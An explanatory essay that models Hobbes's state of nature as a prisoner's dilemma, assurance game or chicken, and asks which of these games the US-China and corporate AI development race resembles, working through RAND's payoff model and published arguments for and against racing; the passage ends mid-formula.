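# Hobbes's State of Nature as a Game, and Which Game the AI Race Is

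## What did Hobbes argue about life without a common power, and how can it be read as a game?

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) wrote his main political work, *Leviathan* (1651), in Paris as an exile from the English Civil War. In it, Hobbes asks how people would live together without a government, when no common power is able to keep them all in awe. Philosophers call this condition the state of nature. Hobbes answered that people would be at war with one another, including those who would rather live quietly, and that the way out is a sovereign, a person or body with enough authority and force to make rules binding on everyone.

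Since the 1960s, philosophers have restated this argument using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They disagree about which game Hobbes described. A handful of companies and two governments are now competing, with no authority above them all, to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and the same disagreement arises over which game they are playing. Whether each side must move as fast as the others, as people often assume when they call the competition a race, depends on how each competitor ranks the possible outcomes. Those rankings also determine what could slow the race down.

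### The argument of chapter 13

Hobbes makes his case in the chapter titled *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* in the Standard Ebooks edition. He begins with equality. People differ in strength and in quickness of mind, but never by so much that anyone is safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal, because prudence comes from experience, and equal time gives people equal experience of whatever they equally apply themselves to. He adds that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution. He needs only rough equality, in which nobody is strong enough to stop worrying about the others. When one competitor is far ahead, this is the premise most open to doubt.

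Hobbes argues that people who are equal in ability have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, neither has reason to give it up, so they become enemies and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. He thinks they are mainly trying to survive, and only sometimes seeking pleasure. Someone who plants, sows and builds on good land, for example, should expect others to join forces and take the crop, and perhaps his life or liberty as well. The invaders gain little security, because they now hold the land and others will come for them.

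Everyone can foresee being attacked, and Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence". He thinks it more reasonable to respond by striking first than by staying at home and defending oneself. This strategy, which he calls "anticipation", means mastering as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. He regards this as no more than self-preservation requires. But he adds that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than safety demands. Because of them, those who would happily live "within modest bounds" could not hold out for long by defence alone, so they too have to expand their power.

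Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes needs lovers of conquest to conclude that life without a common power is war. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, infer that he does not, because such people appear only after he has argued for anticipation. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Hobbes opens the sentence about conquerors with "Also", as though adding a further reason. But he does not use the word "war" in the chapter until he has discussed conquerors and people's anger at being undervalued, and has listed competition, diffidence and glory as the three causes of quarrel.

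Hobbes defines war as a stretch of time in which people's will to fight is known and nothing assures anyone of the contrary, even if no fighting takes place. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. This makes his conclusion weaker than it first sounds, and easier to believe, because he only has to show that people without a government cannot count on being left alone, not that they attack each other every day. He thinks this insecurity is enough to ruin them, since nobody farms, builds, sails or studies without some expectation of keeping the result, and so life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

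Hobbes offers evidence for readers who distrust the deduction. People lock their doors and travel armed even where there are laws and officers to enforce them. He did not believe that the whole world had ever lived in a state of nature, but he points to peoples in America whom he believed to have no government above the family, and to how people live during a civil war. His best example is kings, who have nobody over them and stand in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. But he adds that because kings protect their subjects' industry in this way, the misery of individuals without a government does not follow. This matters for any comparison with modern states, because it means that a state of nature among states is, by Hobbes's own account, dangerous but livable. Chapter 13 contains no argument that kings need a ruler above them.

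### What Hobbes concluded

Hobbes concludes that reason recommends acting peacefully only when there is enough security that others will do the same. In chapters 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, and 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he sets out "laws of nature", which are rules people can work out for themselves and that help keep them alive. The first is to seek peace as far as one has hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up one's right to do anything one likes, provided that others do so too. The third is to keep covenants, which are promises where one party trusts another to perform later. These laws always oblige people to want peace, but oblige them to act on that desire only when it is safe enough, because anyone who is mild and keeps promises where nobody else does becomes "a prey to others". In the state of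 nature, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, so any reasonable suspicion makes a covenant void. Hobbes therefore argues that a sovereign is needed, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words" (chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*). Scholars disagree about what kind of rules the laws of nature are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* traces the rival readings of his moral theory to that disagreement.

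According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Hobbes thought people could not do without a sovereign by simply agreeing not to attack each other. After two people make a non-aggression pact, each still has to decide every day whether to keep it, and their incentives are the same as before. If they did not trust each other then, the pact alone gives them no reason to start.

The Pomona College notes also describe Hobbes as inconsistent on this point, since he holds elsewhere that a prisoner of war who promises a ransom in return for release must pay it, even without a sovereign to enforce the promise. The two claims can be reconciled, because a captor who has released the prisoner has already done his part, whereas the promises Hobbes thinks worthless are those where both sides still have to act. Two AI developers who promised each other to go slowly would be making the kind Hobbes thinks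 worthless, because neither could finish its part first. Each would have to keep holding back month after month.

### Players, moves and payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the subject as the study of how rational players, each acting on their own preferences, together produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. That comes close to describing Hobbes's chapter. The players in a game may be people, companies or governments. Each has a set of moves to choose from, and every combination of the players' moves leads to an outcome. A payoff is a number that records how highly a player ranks an outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Payoffs need not be monetary or selfish. If a player cares about other people's welfare, the payoff already includes it. For many purposes only the ranking matters, not the size of the gaps between the numbers.

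The standard example is a pair of prisoners whom a prosecutor questions separately. In the version that Pomona College uses, if one gives evidence and the other stays silent, the one who talks goes free and the other serves eight years. If both stay silent, each serves two years on a lesser charge. If both talk, each serves five. A prisoner who talks therefore serves five years rather than eight if the other talks, and goes free rather than serving two years if the other stays silent. Talking is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a move that is best for a player whatever the others do. Both prisoners talk and serve five years, although each would prefer the two years they would have served if both had stayed silent.

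The outcome in which both prisoners talk is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of moves from which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. A prisoner who switched to silence while the other kept talking would go from five years to eight.

A player with a dominant strategy does not have to guess what anyone else will do. In the prisoners' case, each needs to know only their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes. They need not know that the other is rational, or how the other ranks the outcomes. But in many games no move is dominant, and the best move depends on what a player expects from the others. Such a game can have several equilibria, and knowing that everyone is rational does not determine which one the players will reach. Fear and distrust can then affect what a rational player does,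 which is why the difference matters for Hobbes.

### From attacking to racing

To read Hobbes's argument as a game, let each player choose between attacking first and lying low. In the AI version, attacking becomes racing, which means developing as fast as possible at some cost in safety. Lying low becomes restraint, which means holding to a slower and safer pace. With two players there are four possible payoffs, and game theorists give them standard letters:

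- T ("temptation") is a player's payoff for racing alone, while the other shows restraint.
- R ("reward") is the payoff for joint restraint.
- P ("punishment") is the payoff for joint racing.
- S ("sucker") is the payoff for restraint alone, while the other races.

The players can be firms or states. At the end of 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi. When the players are states, the United States and China matter most.

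Hobbes's picture fits the governments of the United States and China better than it fits the firms. No higher power can compel either government, and Hobbes's kings were in the same position. Two American firms live under one government that already enforces their contracts and could in principle limit how fast both develop AI. If they race, it is because that government has chosen not to stop them or has failed to. An American firm and a Chinese firm are an intermediate case, since each has a sovereign but they do not share one.

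In the state of nature people fear each other, whereas much of the fear in AI is of the technology itself, because a system that its developer cannot control could harm the developer along with everyone else. A person who strikes first in Hobbes's story becomes safer, at least for a while, but a developer who races may not, and this can change the order of the payoffs.

Reducing the competition to two players also leaves something out. With many players, each player's gain from restraint depends on how many others hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that the philosopher Philip Pettit illustrated with disarmament in a Hobbesian state of nature. Everybody is better off if all disarm, but if one person stays armed, that person can subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than when all were armed. A single holdout in a large group can therefore do far more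 harm than someone who fails to contribute to a shared effort. The two-player games already include this danger in S, the payoff to a player who holds back alone.

### Three orders of payoffs

Three rankings of T, R, P and S cover most of the debate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player likes racing alone best, then joint restraint, then joint racing, then restraint alone. In the assurance game, each player likes joint restraint best, but still prefers joint racing to being the only one to hold back. This game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers steer at each other. The one who swerves loses face, but a collision is the worst result for both. Joint racing is the equivalent of the collision, so a player who is sure that the other will race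 does better to hold back.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. They do not estimate anything about real companies or governments.

| Game | Order of payoffs | T | R | P | S | Nash equilibria | What could bring about restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both race | Force: a penalty for racing |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R highest, P > S | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both hold back, or both race | Information: each learns that the other is holding back |
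| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | One races and the other holds back | A rule about who yields |

(The table leaves out equilibria in which players choose their moves at random.)

Changing one payoff in the prisoner's dilemma produces either of the other two games. Lowering T from 4 to 2 gives an assurance game. This could happen if a developer that raced alone would win a lead but run a serious risk of an accident that hurt it too, and so preferred a safe tie. Lowering P from 1 to −1 instead gives chicken, which could apply if two developers racing at once would probably end in disaster, so that each would rather fall behind. Two observers of the same rivalry can therefore see it as different games if they disagree even slightly about how dangerous AI is and in which circumstances.

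### Why it matters which game it is

In the prisoner's dilemma, information does not help. Even if inspectors could prove to one developer that its rival was holding back, the developer would race, because racing would bring it 4 and joining in the restraint would bring it 3. A large enough penalty would change its choice. If fines or some other penalty reduced each player's payoff from racing by 1.5, racing alone would bring 2.5 against 3 for joint restraint, and joint racing would bring −0.5 against 0 for holding back alone, so restraint would be the dominant strategy. Hobbes states the same condition in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, where he asks for a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach of their covenant".

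The same inspectors would help much more in an assurance game. A developer that knew its rival was holding back would get 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, so it would have no reason to cheat. But if it expects its rival to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races, and the rival reasons the same way. Two developers who both like joint restraint best can therefore end up racing because neither can see what the other is doing.

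In chicken, the players may know everything about each other's preferences and still collide, because each hopes the other will give way. They need a rule that settles who yields. When people can neither divide a thing nor enjoy it in common, Hobbes would have them assign it by lot or take turns, and he counts first possession as a kind of lot. It is harder to say what a lottery for the lead in AI would look like, or why the loser would accept the result.

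A sovereign would work in all three games. On the numbers in the table, the penalty of 1.5 that makes restraint dominant in the prisoner's dilemma also makes it dominant in the assurance game and in chicken. So we can't tell which game Hobbes had in mind from the fact that he prescribed a sovereign, and different passages fit different games. The remark about punishment fits the prisoner's dilemma, where people must be kept from gaining by a breach. But chapter 14 fits an assurance game, because Hobbes argues there that once a common power exists, it is no longer reasonable to fear that the other side will break faith, so whoever is to perform first has to do so.

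Schaefer and Sohn distinguish two ways to read the state of nature. It can be a problem of compliance, where people would break an agreement even if others kept it, or a problem of coordination, where they would want to keep it if they could rely on others to do the same. According to their survey, John Rawls and David Gauthier take the first view and treat the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, while Michael Moehler takes the second and treats it as an assurance game. The difference matters in practice for AI because an authority strong enough to punish the United States or China would be very hard to create and perhaps dangerous. If the rivalry is an assurance game, inspection might be enough without such an authority.

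Later models by Peter Vanderschraaf and Hun Chung drop the assumption that all players are alike. Some players are moderates, who prefer joint restraint to exploiting the others, and some are dominators, who prefer to exploit them. No player can be sure which kind it is facing. A moderate AI developer may therefore have the payoffs of the assurance game without knowing whether its rival has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Even if an inspector reports that the rival is holding back today, the developer can't be sure that it will still do so next year.

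## Is the state of nature a prisoner's dilemma, and is racing the dominant strategy in AI?

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the oldest game-theoretic readings of Hobbes, and one of the bleakest, because even a person certain of being left in peace would attack. *Hobbes and game theory revisited* (Eggers, 2011) traces the debate about this reading to the philosopher David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969). Gauthier compared the state of nature to the problem of international disarmament. John Rawls later called the state of nature the "classical example" of a prisoner's dilemma, as Schaefer and Sohn report.

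Suppose two hostile countries must each decide whether to give up their weapons. A country that stays armed avoids being at its rival's mercy if the rival also stays armed, and gains the upper hand if the rival disarms, so it does better to stay armed either way. Mintoff, in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation*, puts the same argument in Hobbes's terms, as a choice about whether to give up one's right to use force. It is rational to keep the right whatever the other person does, but two people who both keep it live in a balance of terror that is much worse for each than the peace they could have had.

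A prisoner's dilemma requires each side to prefer being armed whether or not its rival is armed. Few people would dispute that disarming next to an armed rival is dangerous. It is less obvious that a country would want to stay armed next to a disarmed one, and most of the disagreement about Hobbes, and about AI, concerns what a player would do if the other side were peaceful.

### RAND's model of the race

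Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Seventy-five years later RAND published a model of the AI race that shows when it has this form. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. These are restraint and racing. The model assumes that exactly one country will get to AGI first, and it has four quantities:

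- A is the payoff to the country that gets there first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology afterwards. The first-mover advantage is A − B.
- x is the chance that a country showing restraint gets there first although its rival is racing. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either of them races. It covers loss of control over AI, its misuse to make weapons, and conflict between great powers.

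The table gives each payoff as a formula and then as a number, for A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1. As before, the numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

| Payoff | Formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T (racing alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 |
| R (joint restraint) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 |
| P (joint racing) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 |
| S (restraint alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 |

A country that races alone, for example, has a 75% chance of getting 10 and a 25% chance of getting 2, which averages 8, or 7 after subtracting the shared cost of 1. Racing therefore yields 7 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 rather than 3 if the rival races. Racing is dominant, so both countries race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back.

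The same comparisons can be made in general terms. R is always higher than P, because c is positive. P is higher than S whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is above zero, which is true as long as coming first is better than coming second. That leaves T and R. T is higher than R if

(1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B,

which simplifies to

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is a country's gain from racing against a rival that holds back. Racing raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. In the example this gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is more than the cost of 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When both countries race, each has the same even chance of coming first as if neither had raced, but is 1 worse off.

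Abraham and colleagues say that the United States and China are locked in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, but they do not claim to know that the condition holds. Under their more exact formula, a large prize is not enough to create the dilemma. If A were 100 and B were 97, AGI would be enormously valuable, but the gain from racing would be only 0.75, and a country that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too.

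The cost c does not affect the choice between P and S, because the model assumes that one racing country already endangers everyone and a second adds no further danger. This is probably the model's most doubtful assumption. Two racing countries may well be more dangerous than one, since each pressures the other to cut corners, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this would change the game.

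### Who thinks racing is dominant?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration said in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that the United States and its allies must win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite all three as examples of the view they oppose.

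People still held this view after the debate of 2024. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and noted that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use this reply to illustrate what they call the prevailing view, that racing is each state's dominant strategy. In September 2026 President Trump was still insisting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

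Much of this supports the prisoner's dilemma less than it seems to. A warning about what will happen if the United States stops and China does not implies that P is higher than S, which is also true in an assurance game. For racing to be dominant, the United States must also prefer to race when it knows that China is holding back. Trump's slogan comes closer to suggesting this preference, since it implies that winning is valuable whatever the other side does. So does Mark Zuckerberg's call in August 2026 for actions that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals.

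### An argument that racing is not dominant

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rebuild the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then change its payoffs one at a time. They think the case rests on four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gets a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
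- Someone else is racing already or is likely to.

Their starting payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and they say only the order matters.

They begin by lowering P from 2 to 1, because they think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. The dangers they list are loss of human control over AI, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war by a country that fears losing, a series of disruptions from which society cannot recover, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Technical research on making AI do what its developers intend would by itself address only the first. The others call for laws, treaties and social adjustment, which a race leaves little time for. A race also undermines the technical research. A test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping, and if new systems arrive twice as fast, researchers have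 half as long to work with each one.

After this change the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since 4 > 3 > 1 > 0. Joint racing is now worse, but neither country has gained a reason to stop. They lower only P here, which is odd because they accept that most of the risks are already present when just one side races. If so, T should fall too. The RAND model subtracts the cost c from T, P and S, and it is the reduction in T that can make restraint worthwhile.

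Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do lower T next, from 4 to 3, but for a different reason. The winner may not be able to dominate anyone, because it might need to be many steps ahead of its competitors, and such a lead is hard to keep. Rivals can steal a model or use its outputs to train their own, and they may sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres before it finishes. AI systems that rapidly improved one another could put one country far ahead, but that country would also be more likely to lose control of them, in which case no government would have the advantage. They admit that none of this is conclusive.

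T and R are now both 3, and they conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is true only of strict dominance. Racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races (1 rather than 0), so a country with any doubt about its rival would still race.

Their case therefore depends on the final change, which raises R from 3 to 5. Countries that cooperate can develop safety techniques together, agree on mandatory testing, and lower the risk of war. With R = 5, each country does best to hold back if the other does, which makes the game an assurance game. But some of that extra value comes from agreements that countries can verify and enforce. Two countries that held back without such agreements might still get only 3, which would make racing the safer choice. The argument shows how the ranking could change, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking already has.

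Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Their payoffs favour racing in that case, though they add that human extinction may be worse than a rival's domination, which could put P below S. They think the question is unrealistic because no rival is certain to race, and a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. A country can influence its rival this way when they meet repeatedly, but not in a game played once with simultaneous moves.

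### Deadlock

Two countries may also race because both prefer joint racing (P) to joint restraint (R). In this game, called Deadlock, the payoff order is T > P > R > S. Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but there is no dilemma, because neither country would be better off if both held back.

The RAND model produces this game if c is negative, meaning that speeding up does good on balance. With c = −1 and the other quantities unchanged, T is 9, P is 7, R is 6 and S is 5. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c implausible for AGI, but it is more plausible as a description of what some people believe. Someone might expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone richer, and think that going slowly would not make it safer because safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss both ideas as common arguments for racing. A person who held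 them firmly enough would see delay as a loss even if every country delayed together.

An observer cannot tell which game two countries are playing just from seeing them race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a race is the only stable outcome when the harm from losing control is low enough, and they note that these cases include the prisoner's dilemma but are not limited to it. Offering an agreement that would bind both sides would help to tell the games apart. Players in the prisoner's dilemma would accept because their payoff would rise from 5 to 6, while players in Deadlock would refuse because theirs would fall from 7 to 6. A refusal would still be weak evidence of Deadlock, since a government may turn down a treaty because it doubts that the other side would be bound.

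### Do the objections to this reading of Hobbes apply to AI?

Several scholars think the prisoner's dilemma misreads Hobbes. Michael Moehler rejects both the one-shot and the repeated version in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009). Schaefer and Sohn raise objections based on Hobbes's wording. One is that Hobbes's moderates prefer peace to exploiting others, whereas everyone in a prisoner's dilemma would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live beside one. Eggers similarly objects that Hobbes's people should attack only because they cannot be sure that others will be peaceful, but he accepts that two dominators who meet face a prisoner's dilemma.

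This objection is weaker against the AI version, because a country in the RAND model doesn't have to enjoy conquest to race against a restrained rival. It races because only one of them can come first, a motive closer to what Hobbes calls competition than to glory. Even a peaceable government could have T above R if it thought the prize large and the danger small. But a government that wanted AI mainly for its hospitals and factories might do nearly as well by coming second, and would then have little reason to race against a country that was holding back.

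Schaefer and Sohn also object that fear makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Hobbes makes distrust a main cause of war, so his people should behave differently once they know whom they are dealing with. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would behave the same whoever they faced. This is a serious problem for the AI version, because the public case for racing is largely based on fear of the other side. If American policy rests on the fear that China will get to AGI first, good evidence that China is not racing ought to change it. Rendall and colleagues claim that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way at all, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. A government in a prisoner's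 dilemma would race regardless of such evidence. People who cite the Chinese threat as their reason for racing, and who would slow down if it disappeared, do not have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If racing were the dominant strategy for China, it should be racing already, unless it lacks the means.

Fear does affect the payoffs. A country that expects to be at its rival's mercy if it comes second will give B a low value, which widens the first-mover advantage and makes racing more attractive. Fear of the technology raises c, which makes racing less attractive.

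The remaining objection is that all the players in a prisoner's dilemma are alike, while Hobbes distinguishes people who want security from people who enjoy conquest. Abraham and colleagues treat their two countries as identical and list this as a limitation. They cite evidence that the United States may care more about developing the most advanced models, and China more about spreading and using them. If so, China loses less by coming second. Suppose, again only for illustration, that China's B is 7 instead of 2. Its payoffs are then T = 8.25, R = 8.5, P = 7.5 and S = 6.75, and it would hold back if the United States did. But the United States still gets 7 by racing alone and 6 from joint restraint, so it races. China expects this and races too, because 7.5 is better than 6.75, so one player with a dominant strategy is enough to produce a race. A model that treats the countries as identical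 could therefore predict the outcome correctly even if it misdescribes China's preferences, but it would be misleading about the remedy. Only the United States would need a new reason to hold back, while China would need only to be sure that the United States was holding back.

### What could stop a race that is dominant

Promises, trust and inspections still cannot stop the race when the payoffs are 7, 6, 5 and 3, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would gain by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise distinguish verification, which only shows what others are doing, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs of a country that breaks an agreement.

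A penalty of 1.5, which made restraint dominant with the payoffs in the earlier table of games, is too small here. Racing alone would bring 5.5, less than the 6 from joint restraint, but joint racing would bring 3.5, still more than the 3 from holding back alone. Each country would then race only if it expected the other to race, so trust would begin to matter. Only a penalty above 2 makes restraint dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that enforcement would have to be very strong, and might have to respond to quite small violations, when a country could be close to a decisive advantage. They find few concrete proposals for such enforcement, and mention severe economic sanctions as a baseline. The penalty also has to take effect while the race is still going on, because a country that has won by enough to dominate the others will not pay a fine afterwards.

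A smaller first-mover advantage would also change the payoffs. If the winner had to give the loser 2.5 of its 10, A would be 7.5 and B 4.5. The gain from racing against a restrained rival would fall to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1, so racing would no longer be dominant. But a promise to share the winnings is the kind Hobbes distrusted, because the winner would have to keep it after gaining the power to ignore it.

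If both governments came to believe that the shared cost c was above 2, with everything else unchanged, each would prefer joint restraint to racing alone. This higher estimate of the danger would put them in an assurance game without relying on anyone's promise or giving anyone the power to punish them.

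## Is it an assurance game, in which rivals race only because they cannot trust each other?

Suppose both governments come to see more danger, and the shared cost c in RAND's model rises from 1 to 3 while everything else stays the same. Racing alone (T) now brings 5, joint restraint (R) 6, joint racing (P) 3 and restraint alone (S) 1. This is an assurance game, so whether a country should race depends on what it expects its rival to do.

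The stag hunt is named after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. In *Assuring Cooperation*'s (2010) retelling, the stag escapes if even one hunter leaves to chase a rabbit, so each hunter should stay only if sure enough that all the others will.

How sure a player needs to be depends on the payoffs. Let p be the probability, in one country's estimate, that the other will hold back. Restraint is then worth 6p + 1(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p). Restraint is worth more when p is above 2/3. A country that holds back gains 1 if it is right about its rival and loses 2 if it is wrong, so it needs odds of better than two to one. In any assurance game the required probability is

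(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

In RAND's model, with the other quantities unchanged, the probability a country must assign to its rival holding back is 2/c. If c were 4 instead of 3, a country would need to be only 50% sure, and if c were 8, only 25%, so the countries need less trust in each other when both fear the technology more.

With more players, each needs more confidence in every one of the others. Suppose that a developer has nine rivals and that restraint is better for it only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that all nine hold back. If the rivals decide independently, the developer has to be about 96% sure that each one will hold back.

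### Moehler's reading of the laws of nature

Michael Moehler gets the same two-thirds from different numbers (R = 4, T = 3, P = 0, S = −2) in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*. He bases his argument largely on the difference between two of Hobbes's laws of nature. A player in an assurance game will hold back if others do too, which is the condition the second law sets. The third law, on keeping covenants, is for people who may be tempted to break them. Hobbes illustrates this temptation with a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him.

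Moehler argues that once society exists, the sovereign must always punish the Foole for breaking faith, if necessary by exclusion or death. But he thinks lack of assurance is what keeps people from forming a society in the first place. Even people who think ahead and believe that others do too will not generally cooperate in the state of nature, because they can't be sure enough of each other.

The second law does not settle the matter by itself, because two players in a prisoner's dilemma would also agree to give up the right to attack if a single binding act took it from both, moving each from P to R. Hobbes gives better evidence when he says that people whose partner has already performed have good reason to do their part. In a prisoner's dilemma they would do better to cheat, while in an assurance game, as Moehler notes, it is rational to cooperate with someone who has cooperated first.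 Eggers, however, expects that many who performed first in the state of nature would be betrayed.

Moehler also shows how a sovereign can turn one game into the other. In his example, the Foole gets 6 from cheating undetected, −2 if the sovereign catches and kills her, and 4 from cooperating with people who cooperate. If she thinks the chance of detection is 3/8, cheating is worth 3 on average, so she does better to cooperate, as she would at any chance above 1/4. She still has to believe that other people will obey. *Assuring Cooperation* makes the same point about authority in general, arguing that it is sensible to fear a would-be sovereign only if enough others do, so even Hobbes's remedy leaves people in an assurance game.

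### Why would rational players fight if they could have peace?

Hobbes wanted to show that life without a sovereign is war, but an assurance game has an equilibrium in which everyone is at peace. As Eggers states the objection, if one player holds back, the other should too, so a player who foresees this can safely hold back first. War then looks like a mistake that rational people would avoid.

This argument works if one player can move first, visibly and permanently. A country that permanently shut down its AGI programme would get 6, because its rival would prefer joint restraint at 6 to racing alone at 5. But a country that only goes slowly can speed up later. When both countries choose at once, or can change course unseen, neither can respond to the other's first move. A rational country will race if it expects its rival to race, and if the rival knows this and doubts that the country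 trusts it, the rival will race too. Two rational countries could therefore end up either both racing or both holding back.

The objection does establish that an assurance game can show that war is possible but not that it is inevitable, so something else has to explain why war happens. Hobbes's definition of war leaves him less to explain, because he counts people as being at war even when they only lack assurance of peace. In the running example, two countries that were each 60% sure the other would hold back would still both race.

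Eggers thinks fear of death is the missing explanation. If you don't attack, the other person may kill you, and Hobbes's people want above all to avoid being killed. Eggers therefore expects them to follow a "maximin" rule, choosing the move whose worst result is least bad. In the example, the worst payoff is 3 from racing and 1 from restraint, so a country following this rule would race.

Maximin is a very cautious rule because it ignores probabilities. A player who follows it would attack a neighbour even if the neighbour were 99% certain to be peaceful. *Assuring Cooperation*, in its discussion of David Gauthier's theory, calls people with Hobbes's overriding concern for survival "inordinately risk-averse". The rule is also less useful for AI than for Hobbes's story. If the worst result is a superintelligence that nobody controls, a country could face it either by racing and building it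 or by holding back while its rival builds it, so maximin favours neither choice.

A milder kind of caution also favors racing here. A country that doesn't know what its rival will do might treat the two moves as equally likely. Restraint would then be worth 3.5 on average and racing 4. Game theorists therefore call joint racing the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the one whose move does better against a rival who is equally likely to do either. Joint restraint would be better for both countries, but racing is safer for each. Risk dominance switches to joint restraint when the required probability crosses one half, which in this model happens at c = 4. Above that value, complete ignorance about the rival would be a reason to hold back. Risk dominance indicates which move a government should favor when it knows nothing about its rival, but it does not predict what real governments will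 do.

Promises do little to help, even though neither side wants to cheat. A country does better if its rival holds back, whatever it plans to do itself. It gets 6 rather than 1 if it holds back, and 5 rather than 3 if it races. So even a country that had decided to race out of distrust would promise to go slowly.

### How much danger makes the AI race a stag hunt?

The prisoner's dilemma is still a common starting point for models of AI competition. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins by supposing that the United States and China play it once, and finds that they sabotage each other although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts the premise behind such models. She argues that going fast is not clearly in a racer's own interest.

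An essay of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, turns this doubt into a calculation. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. Whoever builds it first has a probability q of losing control of it, which is a catastrophe worth D to both sides. If the winner keeps control, winning is worth W, and being beaten is worth L. D and L are negative. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The payoffs are:

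- T = (1 − q)W + qD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD
- S = (1 − q)L + qD

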